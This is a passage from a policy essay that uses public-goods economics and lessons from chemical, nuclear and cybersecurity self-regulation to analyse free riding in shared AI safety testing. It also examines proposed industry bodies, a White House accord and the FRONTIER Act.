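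A purely selfish player would contribute nothing. In 12 earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, players contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of their tokens at the start, but by the final round 73 percent of players contributed nothing.

Group size matters less than Olson's argument would suggest. If an experimenter always multiplies the pot by 1.6, a player gets back 0.4 of each token in a group of four, but only 0.04 in a group of 40. Players in the larger group have more people to rely on, but also less reason to give. Isaac and Walker (1988) separated these two effects in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. They found that members of larger groups gave less when the return to each player fell, but they found no effect from group size alone.

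*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that Isaac, Walker and Williams found higher contributions in groups of 40 and 100 than in smaller groups when each contributed token paid every player 0.3. When it paid 0.75, group size made no significant difference. These results fit Oliver and Marwell's view that adding members is a bigger problem for a shared testing team than for a published test.

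### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter were mainly interested in what happens when players can punish each other. In half of the rounds, players saw what each member of their group had given and could then pay to fine somebody. The fine reduced that player's earnings, and nobody received the money. The first token spent on a fine took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and large fines cost more per point.

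Suppose the other three players in the example each spend one token to fine the player who gives nothing. The free rider is left with 30.8 tokens instead of 44, which is less than the 32 they would have had by giving everything. But a selfish player would never pay for a fine, since it costs money and brings nothing back in the final round or in a group about to break up. So among selfish players, the option to punish should make no difference. The table shows the average number of tokens that players actually gave, out of 20.

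| | All ten rounds | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| **New group each round, no fines** | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| **New group each round, fines** | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout, no fines** | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| **Same group throughout, fines** | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without fines, contributions declined towards zero. With fines, they held steady or rose, and eight of the ten groups that stayed together finished at or close to full contribution. When the experimenters introduced fines halfway through a session, the threat alone was enough to make players give more in the next round, before anyone had been fined.

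Players also tended to give more after they were fined. In the groups that stayed together, Fehr and Gächter counted 125 fines on players who had given less than the maximum, and 89 percent of those players gave more in the next round.

But fines can also reduce earnings. Groups that stayed together earned less with fines than without them until the fourth round, and groups that changed every round earned less until the last two. Some players also fined people who had given more than average. Fehr and Gächter's possible explanations include revenge and wanting to come out ahead of the others. The same motives could lead a company to write a hostile test report on a competitor.

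Punishment seems to work in both small and large groups. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues compared groups of four and 40, keeping each player's return per token contributed the same. Punishment improved efficiency more in the groups of 40, even though 40 people have more trouble coordinating whom to fine.

The effect of fines in the Zurich experiment is hard to isolate because players in the games with fines saw every individual contribution after each round, while players in the games without fines saw only the group's total. Some of the improvement may have come from people knowing that others could see what they gave. If so, an association could get part of the benefit by circulating a list of contributions, which is much easier to arrange than a penalty.

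### Are students a good model of companies?

The 112 players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were students who weren't studying economics. Each earned about $32 in two hours and never learned who else was in their group. They knew exactly what a token in the pot was worth, and a computer accurately reported everyone's contribution. AI developers, by contrast, don't know what a shared test is worth to their competitors, and they can't tell whether a competitor that sends no findings has any.

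The students' motives may not carry over to companies either. Fehr and Gächter think players punish because they hate being the "sucker" who gives while others take. A student can act on that feeling immediately by spending a few tokens. A company would need a lawful way to penalise the other firm and a manager willing to spend money on it. Some executives do bear grudges, but shareholders rarely want to pay for acting on them. The company might also need the other firm's cooperation next month.

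In other ways, companies should find cooperation easier than the participants did. The experimenters shuffled the order in which contributions appeared so that nobody could build a reputation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can identify each other and make agreements. The experiments are good evidence that people will pay to enforce a norm they can observe, but because of these differences I wouldn't use their percentages to predict what six developers would give.

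### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

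According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes told a company to keep reducing its waste but not by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described this approach as soft, with no force behind it.

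King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The number of participating firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business.

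The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they did more of their business in chemicals. Olson would have predicted this, because such firms lose most when the industry's reputation suffers. But members also polluted more than similar firms outside. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had more to gain from membership, since it made them look like other firms and gave them something to point to after an accident.

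Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data therefore give no sign that Responsible Care improved members' relative emissions, though they don't show that it did harm.

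The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One possible reason King and Lenox give is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and the public to the firms outside it.

The record on accidents looks better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the voluntary programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Another method in the paper gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, it makes sense that a voluntary programme would reduce accidents more than routine pollution. An explosion damages the firm's own plant, so the firm has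 reason to use good advice on preventing one, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required outside certification. According to Quality Digest, certifiers visited a company's headquarters and its plants to check that its management system met one of two standards. Companies also had to report performance data, which the association put on its website.

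Two later studies compared plants in the programme with plants outside it, using data from 1996 to 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Both studies could have missed a modest effect, particularly on accidents, which are rare.

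These results suggest that auditors alone may not fix a weak voluntary code. King had argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes usually combine clear and impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. Certification supplied the checks, but a certifier can confirm that a plant has a proper system for managing waste without confirming that the plant releases less of it.

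The White House accord has a similar weakness because it sets no common testing method. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own testing procedure perfectly without showing whether that procedure would catch a dangerous model.

### Nuclear power: inspection by one's peers

The American nuclear industry's response to its own disaster was much more demanding. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the electricity companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996, *Learning by Accident?*). The FMF's revenue 40 years later was $3 million, with neither figure adjusted for inflation.

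INPO inspects its members, and in 2011 Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that these inspections covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. An INPO executive told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that when inspectors find a serious gap, they document it and its causes and work with the plant to close it. INPO has 300 permanent staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. All the plants now report the same performance data, so a manager can compare a reactor with all the others.

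INPO's board consists of the chief executives of the companies it inspects, which could make it lenient, but several things work against that. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says the companies gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change because they recognised that one company's conduct affects them all. Three of the five people on each panel that accredits training programmes must also come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the regulator reviews the accreditation process every year.

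INPO can also turn to the regulator as a last resort. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They summarise Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents in a 1994 study. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also thought it helped that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost little by showing the others how it ran a plant.

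Reactor owners also have a financial reason to watch each other, because under the Price-Anderson Act they share the cost of a serious accident at anyone's reactor through charges imposed afterwards. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover at about $660 million per accident at the time, including ordinary private insurance. They calculated that owners would take more care if those with riskier reactors paid more, instead of everyone paying the same. Private insurers do distinguish between reactors to some extent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

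### Did INPO make reactors safer?

David and colleagues examined unplanned shutdowns at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. Most of these begin with a "scram", in which control rods drop into the core within seconds to stop the reaction. Scrams strain the equipment and can lead to other failures, so a reactor with fewer scrams is probably safer.

Compared with the years up to 1979, the average risk of an unplanned reactor shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. Reactors with poor earlier records improved the most, which is the kind of result Responsible Care's designers had hoped for.

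INPO's contribution to this is much harder to determine. The NRC tightened its own rules and inspections in the same years, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for long periods. Every company joined INPO almost at once, so there were no American non-members to compare with the members. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC. I think INPO and the NRC both deserve credit, because each seems to have made the other more effective.

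INPO's members also gained directly. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million, and a reactor that keeps running sells more electricity. Much of what INPO asked for therefore paid for itself. This makes its success a less impressive example of overcoming free riding, but a more useful model for AI testing, because a programme that also helps developers avoid expensive failures will be easier to sustain than one that depends on sacrifice.

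### The new reactor companies

The nuclear industry is becoming more like AI. Dozens of young companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme that was also in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO's Jeff Place said that most of the leading firms were in the supplier programme, had signed confidentiality agreements or had begun talks. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join that year.

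These companies compete for customers and investors, and want to keep their designs secret. Gallier reports that INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements so that they can talk to it at all. Many also have no working reactor yet, so they have little experience to share and can't see what membership would save them. Staying out may be premature caution in some cases and free riding in others. Outsiders benefit if INPO's members avoid an accident that would turn the public against every reactor.

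Devanney calls INPO a bloated monopoly controlled by large utilities that don't welcome new competition, and says a plant's dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. A small company might reasonably decide that it can't afford to follow rules written for much larger reactors.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the change partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but INPO built that process while companies also faced a strict regulator. INPO may become less effective if the NRC relaxes its oversight because of INPO's success.

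### Cybersecurity: who sends the warnings?

Companies in banking, electricity and other sectors exchange warnings about cyberattacks through sharing centres. A common complaint is that many members receive warnings but few send any. This fits the models in which a firm gains nothing by sharing if the others will share anyway, and the FMF's private channel could have the same problem.

However, members that send no warnings aren't necessarily free riding. Suppose a centre has 100 members and 10 send warnings. If 60 are small firms with no staff who can spot a new attack, they have nothing to send, and at most 30 are holding back. Some of those may have seen only attacks that the centre already knew about. The number of warnings is also a poor measure of what a member contributes, since it can send thousands of suspicious internet addresses that nobody needs and fail to report an important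 break-in.

The FMF should have fewer members that are unable to contribute, because all six are large companies and its entry rules require expertise. If one of them shared nothing for a year, that would be more suspicious than if a small bank did the same. But FMF members also compete more directly than many members of a sector-wide centre, so they have more reason to withhold findings.

A useful measure for either kind of channel would be how often a member knew of a serious problem before someone else reported it. After an incident, investigators could sometimes find this out by comparing the dates in each company's records.

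### Which comparison fits AI testing?

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity sharing | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | About 1,500, a tenth of them members | 26 utilities in 2011 | Many, of very different sizes | A handful of frontier developers |
| **Effect of one firm's accident on the others** | Loss of public trust | Loss of trust and a share of the bill | Attackers may reuse the method | Possible loss of trust; the same flaw may affect several models |
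| **Can members see who contributes?** | Poorly, under self-assessment | Well, through inspections and shared data | Poorly | Well for money, poorly for findings |
| **Commercial rivalry over what they share** | Moderate | Low for utilities, higher for new companies | Usually low | High for unreleased models, lower for attacks |
| **Regulator in the background** | Yes, but not enforcing the code | Strong, and in contact with INPO | Varies by sector | Powerful in the United States, with unpublished demands |

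The laboratory games most closely match contributions of money, because gifts add up and an association can easily report who gave what. They suggest that the AI Safety Fund missed an easy opportunity to encourage giving when it named its supporters without saying how much each had given. For sharing findings, the games are a poor guide and cybersecurity is a better comparison, because it is hard to tell whether a member that reports nothing has found anything.

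Responsible Care is most relevant to AI developers' promises about their internal conduct. Like the chemical industry's codes, these promises can attract firms that want the reputation more than the work. King and Lenox could use emissions reports to check chemical firms' conduct, but there is no comparable public record of what AI developers' models do during internal tests.

Nuclear power is the best comparison for letting outsiders into a company. METR's staff inside Anthropic do work similar to that of INPO's inspectors, though INPO covers every operating plant and METR can go only where a developer invites it. But the old utilities had much less to fear from an inspector who had just visited a competitor. AI developers are closer to the reactor startups in this respect. One of these startups, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it did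 not yet understand how the NRC would oversee small reactors. An AI developer might well say that it is too early to open its records while the White House keeps its testing framework secret.

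## Rewards and obligations that could raise contributions

Olson's remedy for free riding was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed. He argued that the American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors more by offering members its journals and help with malpractice suits than by lobbying for doctors, which also helped non-members.

A selective incentive only has to exceed the difference between what a contribution costs a developer and what the developer gains from it. In the example of developers A and B, a contribution costs $6 million and gives the contributor tests worth $4 million, so a private reward of a little over $2 million is enough. A penalty of the same size for not contributing would work equally well, and it would never have to be collected if everyone contributed, whereas a reward has to be paid to every contributor.

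### What a contributor gets for itself

In *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (1984) studied contributions that produce both a shared good and a private benefit for the giver, which they called joint products. If the private benefit becomes more valuable as the shared good grows, one party's contribution can encourage others to contribute more rather than less.

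Suppose a shared test is worth $4 million to a developer that only downloads it, but $5.5 million to one that helped pay for and write the tests, because its staff learn how to interpret the results. A contribution still costs $6 million. If A gives nothing, B loses $0.5 million by contributing. If A contributes, B gains $5 million by contributing too (two tests worth $5.5 million each, minus the $6 million cost) and only $4 million by holding back, so A's contribution gives B a reason to contribute.

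Contributors to AI testing can get several private returns, but each encourages a different kind of contribution.

| Private return | What earns it | What it mostly encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Members-only findings | Joining and paying dues | Membership |
| Early warning of flaws in one's own model | Letting testers in | Access |
| Public reputation and customer trust | Giving that outsiders can see | Named gifts and announcements |
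| Recruitment | Work that researchers can see | Published methods and tools |
| Influence over standards | Staff on the drafting committee | Drafting and attendance |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives members its private findings whether or not they contribute any, so receiving those findings gives members no incentive to share their own. Early warning of problems is a better incentive, because developers get testers' reports only if they give testers access. However, it gives developers no reason to pass those reports on.

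Contributing to shared testing could help developers recruit, which could matter a lot in a field with so few experts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes two researchers, formerly at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who warned publicly in September that the industry was endangering lives. A developer known for sharing safety work might keep such people more easily. But these two were worried about the dangers of AI as a whole, and a donation to a testing fund might not have changed their minds.

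Influence over standards is probably the most valuable private return for a large developer. A company that helps write a test can make sure the test suits its software and that its models do reasonably well. This influence benefits the company more as more competitors adopt the standard, so it has a reason to keep contributing. Unfortunately, some of the gain comes at the expense of competitors that didn't help write it.

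### Why visible giving pays better

Customers and journalists can reward a developer only for contributions they can see. Suppose a developer can spend $3 million either on a named gift to a testing fund or on preparing a confidential set of findings for competitors. The gift is worth $5 million to others and brings the developer $4 million of good publicity. The findings are worth $30 million to others, six times as much, but bring the developer only $1 million of goodwill, so it will make the gift.

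Even a visible gift may be small. The AI Safety Fund lists its supporters without amounts, so a gift of $100,000 would be listed the same way as one of $3 million. A company can also get credit for something it would have done anyway. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to.

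Companies usually get more attention for making a promise than for keeping it. Before Donald Trump returned to office, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would stand by the voluntary safety commitments they had made to President Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes. It also cites an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red teaming and cybersecurity but more left to do on publicly reporting what models can do and giving outsiders ways to report flaws. The joint-products model predicts roughly this pattern, since a company benefits directly from securing its own systems. The review also found progress on research into risks to society, which fits the model less well.

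An industry body could correct some of this by publishing what each member gave. For confidential findings, recipients could rate how useful each report was, and an outside auditor could publish a yearly score for each member without revealing the contents. Members might trade good ratings, so the auditor would have to check a sample of ratings against the fixes that recipients made.

### Matching and levies

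The six firms in the earlier example raise $12 million for a common fund when $72 million would be best, and an outside grant of up to $12 million only replaces money they would have given. If the outside funder instead adds a dollar for every dollar a firm gives, each firm's dollar buys two dollars' worth of tests, and the firms keep giving until the fund holds $24 million, half of it theirs. Reaching $72 million would take five matching dollars for every dollar given, or $60 million from the funder.

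The firms could also match one another's contributions. If all six agreed to give a dollar whenever any one of them did, each firm's dollar would put six into the fund. They would stop at a total of $72 million, or $12 million each. Matching needs no outside money, but each firm would rather stay out and let the other five sign the agreement, so it should take effect only if all six sign. A developer that wants a much larger fund should welcome those terms, while one that finds the AI Safety Fund big enough should refuse them. The firms' responses would therefore help to show why the fund is so small.

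A levy takes away each company's choice of how much to give. It could be charged on revenue, which companies already measure for other purposes. A fee of 0.05 percent on combined revenue of $144 billion would raise the $72 million. But a developer that gives its models away may earn very little from a dangerous one, and a company like Google earns most of its revenue from products other than AI models.

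A fee on the computing power used in training would cover models that earn no revenue. But it would undercharge a company that copied a competitor's model by distillation, since copying takes less computing power than the original training. It would also charge for training that makes a model safer unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. Basing the fee on both revenue and computing power seems more sensible than using either alone.

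### Pledges that bind only if others join

Under an assurance contract, nobody pays unless enough others sign. Suppose a set of tests costs $30 million and is worth $8 million to each of six developers. An organiser asks each for a $5 million pledge and collects the money only if all six sign. If the other five sign, a developer gains $3 million by joining them and nothing by refusing, since its refusal stops the project. But if it expects another developer to refuse, it expects to gain nothing by signing, so even a small legal bill might deter it.

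Tabarrok (1998) solved this in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* by having the organiser pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose the organiser now asks each developer for $5.5 million and promises each signer $0.5 million if fewer than six sign. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars.

| | The other five all sign | At least one other refuses |
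|---|---|---|
| **Developer signs** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Developer refuses** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do. If all six realise this, they all sign, the organiser keeps $3 million for its work, and nobody receives the failure payment.

Requiring all six signatures gives each developer a veto, which it could use to demand better terms. The organiser could instead require only five and charge each signatory $6.5 million. The five would gain $1.5 million each, but the sixth would get $8 million worth of tests for free, so every developer would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign. The organiser also needs to know fairly well what the tests are worth to each developer. If one values them at only $5 million, it will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other five $2.5 million. A philanthropic funder could take on that risk for much less than the $30 million it would cost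 to build the tests itself.

The offer would also help identify free riders. A developer that values the tests at more than $5.5 million loses money by refusing to sign, so a refusal suggests that it values them less or that something else, such as legal advice, is stopping it.

### Who enforces the rules

Developers can also free ride on others' efforts to penalize those who stop contributing. Suppose one of six developers stops sending findings worth $4 million to each of the other five. Any one of the five could make it resume by complaining in public and refusing joint work, at a cost of $5 million in lost cooperation. The five would gain $20 million in total from the findings, but the developer that complained would have a net loss of $1 million, and each would rather leave the complaint to another.

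*Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) analyses second-order free riding, which means leaving others to reward contributors or punish those who don't contribute. Enforcement can be less of a burden than contributing, however, so a member may find it worthwhile to press others to contribute while contributing nothing itself. Heckathorn called this hypocritical cooperation. An AI company might do this by calling for strict common standards but sending nobody to help write them. Its pressure would still be useful if it made the others contribute.

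Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages that had successfully shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. Their arrangements had in common clear boundaries, rules that users helped to make, and monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people grazing too many cows could keep half of the fine, so enforcement paid for itself. On some canals, farmers took turns drawing water, and the farmer waiting next would notice if the one before took too long.

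Ostrom also found that penalties usually started small and rose with repeated or serious violations. A small first penalty is enough to show members that somebody is checking. It also allows for honest mistakes, and members are more likely to impose it than to expel a neighbour they still have to work with.

The FMF could follow much of this advice. It could use members' dues to pay somebody to check contributions, so that no company has to complain about another. It could send a private warning for a first lapse, then charge a fee for the next, and later suspend the member's vote on standards. But it should be careful about withholding safety findings as a punishment. Taking away a farmer's turn at the canal leaves more water for the others, but a developer that doesn't hear about a flaw may release a model that harms the public and the whole industry's reputation.

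### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body with more power than the FMF. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

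The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The law helps FINRA solve the free-rider problem by requiring nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. Members pay fees that depend partly on revenue, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

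The proposed Authority would start without that help. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies are planning it without government oversight. They had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

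The Authority's planned work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and certifying independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they already made. The working group hadn't settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government institute, had too few resources for the job, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work.

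Certification could become a strong selective incentive. If banks or insurers required models to be examined by a certified auditor, a developer outside the scheme would lose sales. Shared incident reports would also let each member learn from the others' accidents. A new member would get something for its money that it couldn't get alone, which donors to the AI Safety Fund did not.

Membership is still unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its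 own products. Without a law, the Authority could do little to a company that refused to join.

Little is known about the certifying body's enforcement powers or fees. Its choice of staff also raises a question about independence. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Elizabeth Barnes of METR, although the working group had not approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the post while still running METR, the head of an assessor would be advising the body that certifies assessors.

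The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of them appears to have announced by early December that the Authority was operating.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the administration's backing but commits the companies to less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, but Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, did not.

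According to Mascellino, each signatory promised internal controls, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside audit and oversight by a board committee. Zuckerberg could sign without giving up his objection to industry-wide coordination, because each step concerns a company's own models and each company chooses its own auditor.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for the companies' commitments. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

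The reported deadlines don't cover the promise to develop common standards, which is the accord's main contribution to shared safety work. A company could meet every deadline while leaving the other companies to develop the standards.

CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. According to KIOS, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Publicity may be enough to get the companies to hire auditors, because anyone can see in January whether a company has one, but it will do less to make the audits thorough. A company could also face export controls, as Anthropic did in June, though it can't tell in advance which lapse would trigger them.

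The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. That gives the signatories some reason to behave well, if they think good conduct will prevent stricter rules. But each could also rely on the other five to make self-regulation look credible.

### Independent verification in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside assessment of the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

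| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an annual outside audit; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

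*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have a new official in the Commerce Department license the verifiers. A verifier could see unredacted records and talk to staff. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version before the government saw it. The developer would have to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

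The verifier would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This test is broader than whether the precautions are profitable for the company, because it counts deaths and damage suffered by people who never bought the product.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so a lenient verifier might win more business. But the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. In the earlier example, a severe report cost the assessor $0.8 million in expected business and a lenient one $0.5 million. If the threat of losing its licence doubled the 5 percent chance that leniency would ruin the assessor, leniency would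 cost $1 million, and the assessor would do better by reporting honestly.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could also request the reports and sue for penalties themselves, so violations could be punished even if the federal government was too busy to act. The penalties are graduated, roughly as Ostrom would recommend, from $10,000 a day for failing to register to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

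But the registration fee would cover only the cost of registration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new official would also have to write the rules for safety frameworks and verifiers, review incident reports and grant licences. Taxpayers would have to pay for that work. The bill also wouldn't set up a fund for shared tests, so each of the largest developers would mostly pay for an assessment of itself.

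The bill hadn't passed as of early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred it to two committees in July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the related bills could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan instead began revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but no new text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

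If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House and the main committee responsible for the bill, as Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Even if the bill became law in January 2027 in its July form, the largest developers would have until at least July 2028 to hire a verifier if the official took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules.

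### Barriers, outsiders and token compliance

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The companies that pay for a standards body may well write rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. An opinion article, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could keep new developers out even if the rules were fair. It also cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI might want to make its competitors bear the same safety costs as it does, or to reduce their number.

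The bill's tiers address part of this objection. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would be in the top tier, and federal auditors would examine the market for verifiers every year, including any barriers to entry. The middle tier is harder on newer companies. A $5 million audit is 10% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. But any company in that tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so it can probably afford the audit. The proposed Authority would need similar protections, such as fees scaled to revenue and seats for small developers on its committees.

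Foreign and open-weight developers could stay outside a voluntary body. This matters most for containment and repairs, which are weakest-link goods, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the developer that does the least. A law can reach foreign companies that want American customers, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The FRONTIER Act's top tier also depends on revenue, so a developer that gave away an equally dangerous model might never need a licensed verifier, though it would still have to file the basic reports.

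Companies that rely on the same test can all miss the same flaws. If three independent tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1 percent, but if three companies use the same test, the chance stays at 20 percent. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build, so any single standard test probably has serious gaps.

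The bill's supporters reply that it licenses verifiers instead of fixing one method in law. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* makes this case, and so does Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted independent verification. Fathom expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. They may, but they would also compete for business from developers, who don't always want the hardest test. A reasonable compromise would be to share the expensive software and computing while requiring each assessor to write its own questions.

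Finally, a company that has to contribute may do it badly. A levy mostly avoids this, because a reluctant company's dollar buys as much as a willing one's. A company required to send staff or findings can more easily contribute something useless, and the chemical industry's code showed that a company can follow the required procedures without reducing the harm. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this with two separate checks. The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough.

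A legal minimum may still become the most that companies are willing to do. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access when no law required it, partly to compete with OpenAI for public trust. If every large developer had to hire a verifier, the public might stop noticing which of them went further. Publishing what each verifier could and couldn't see would preserve some of that competition, and the bill requires assessment reports to describe any important limits on access.
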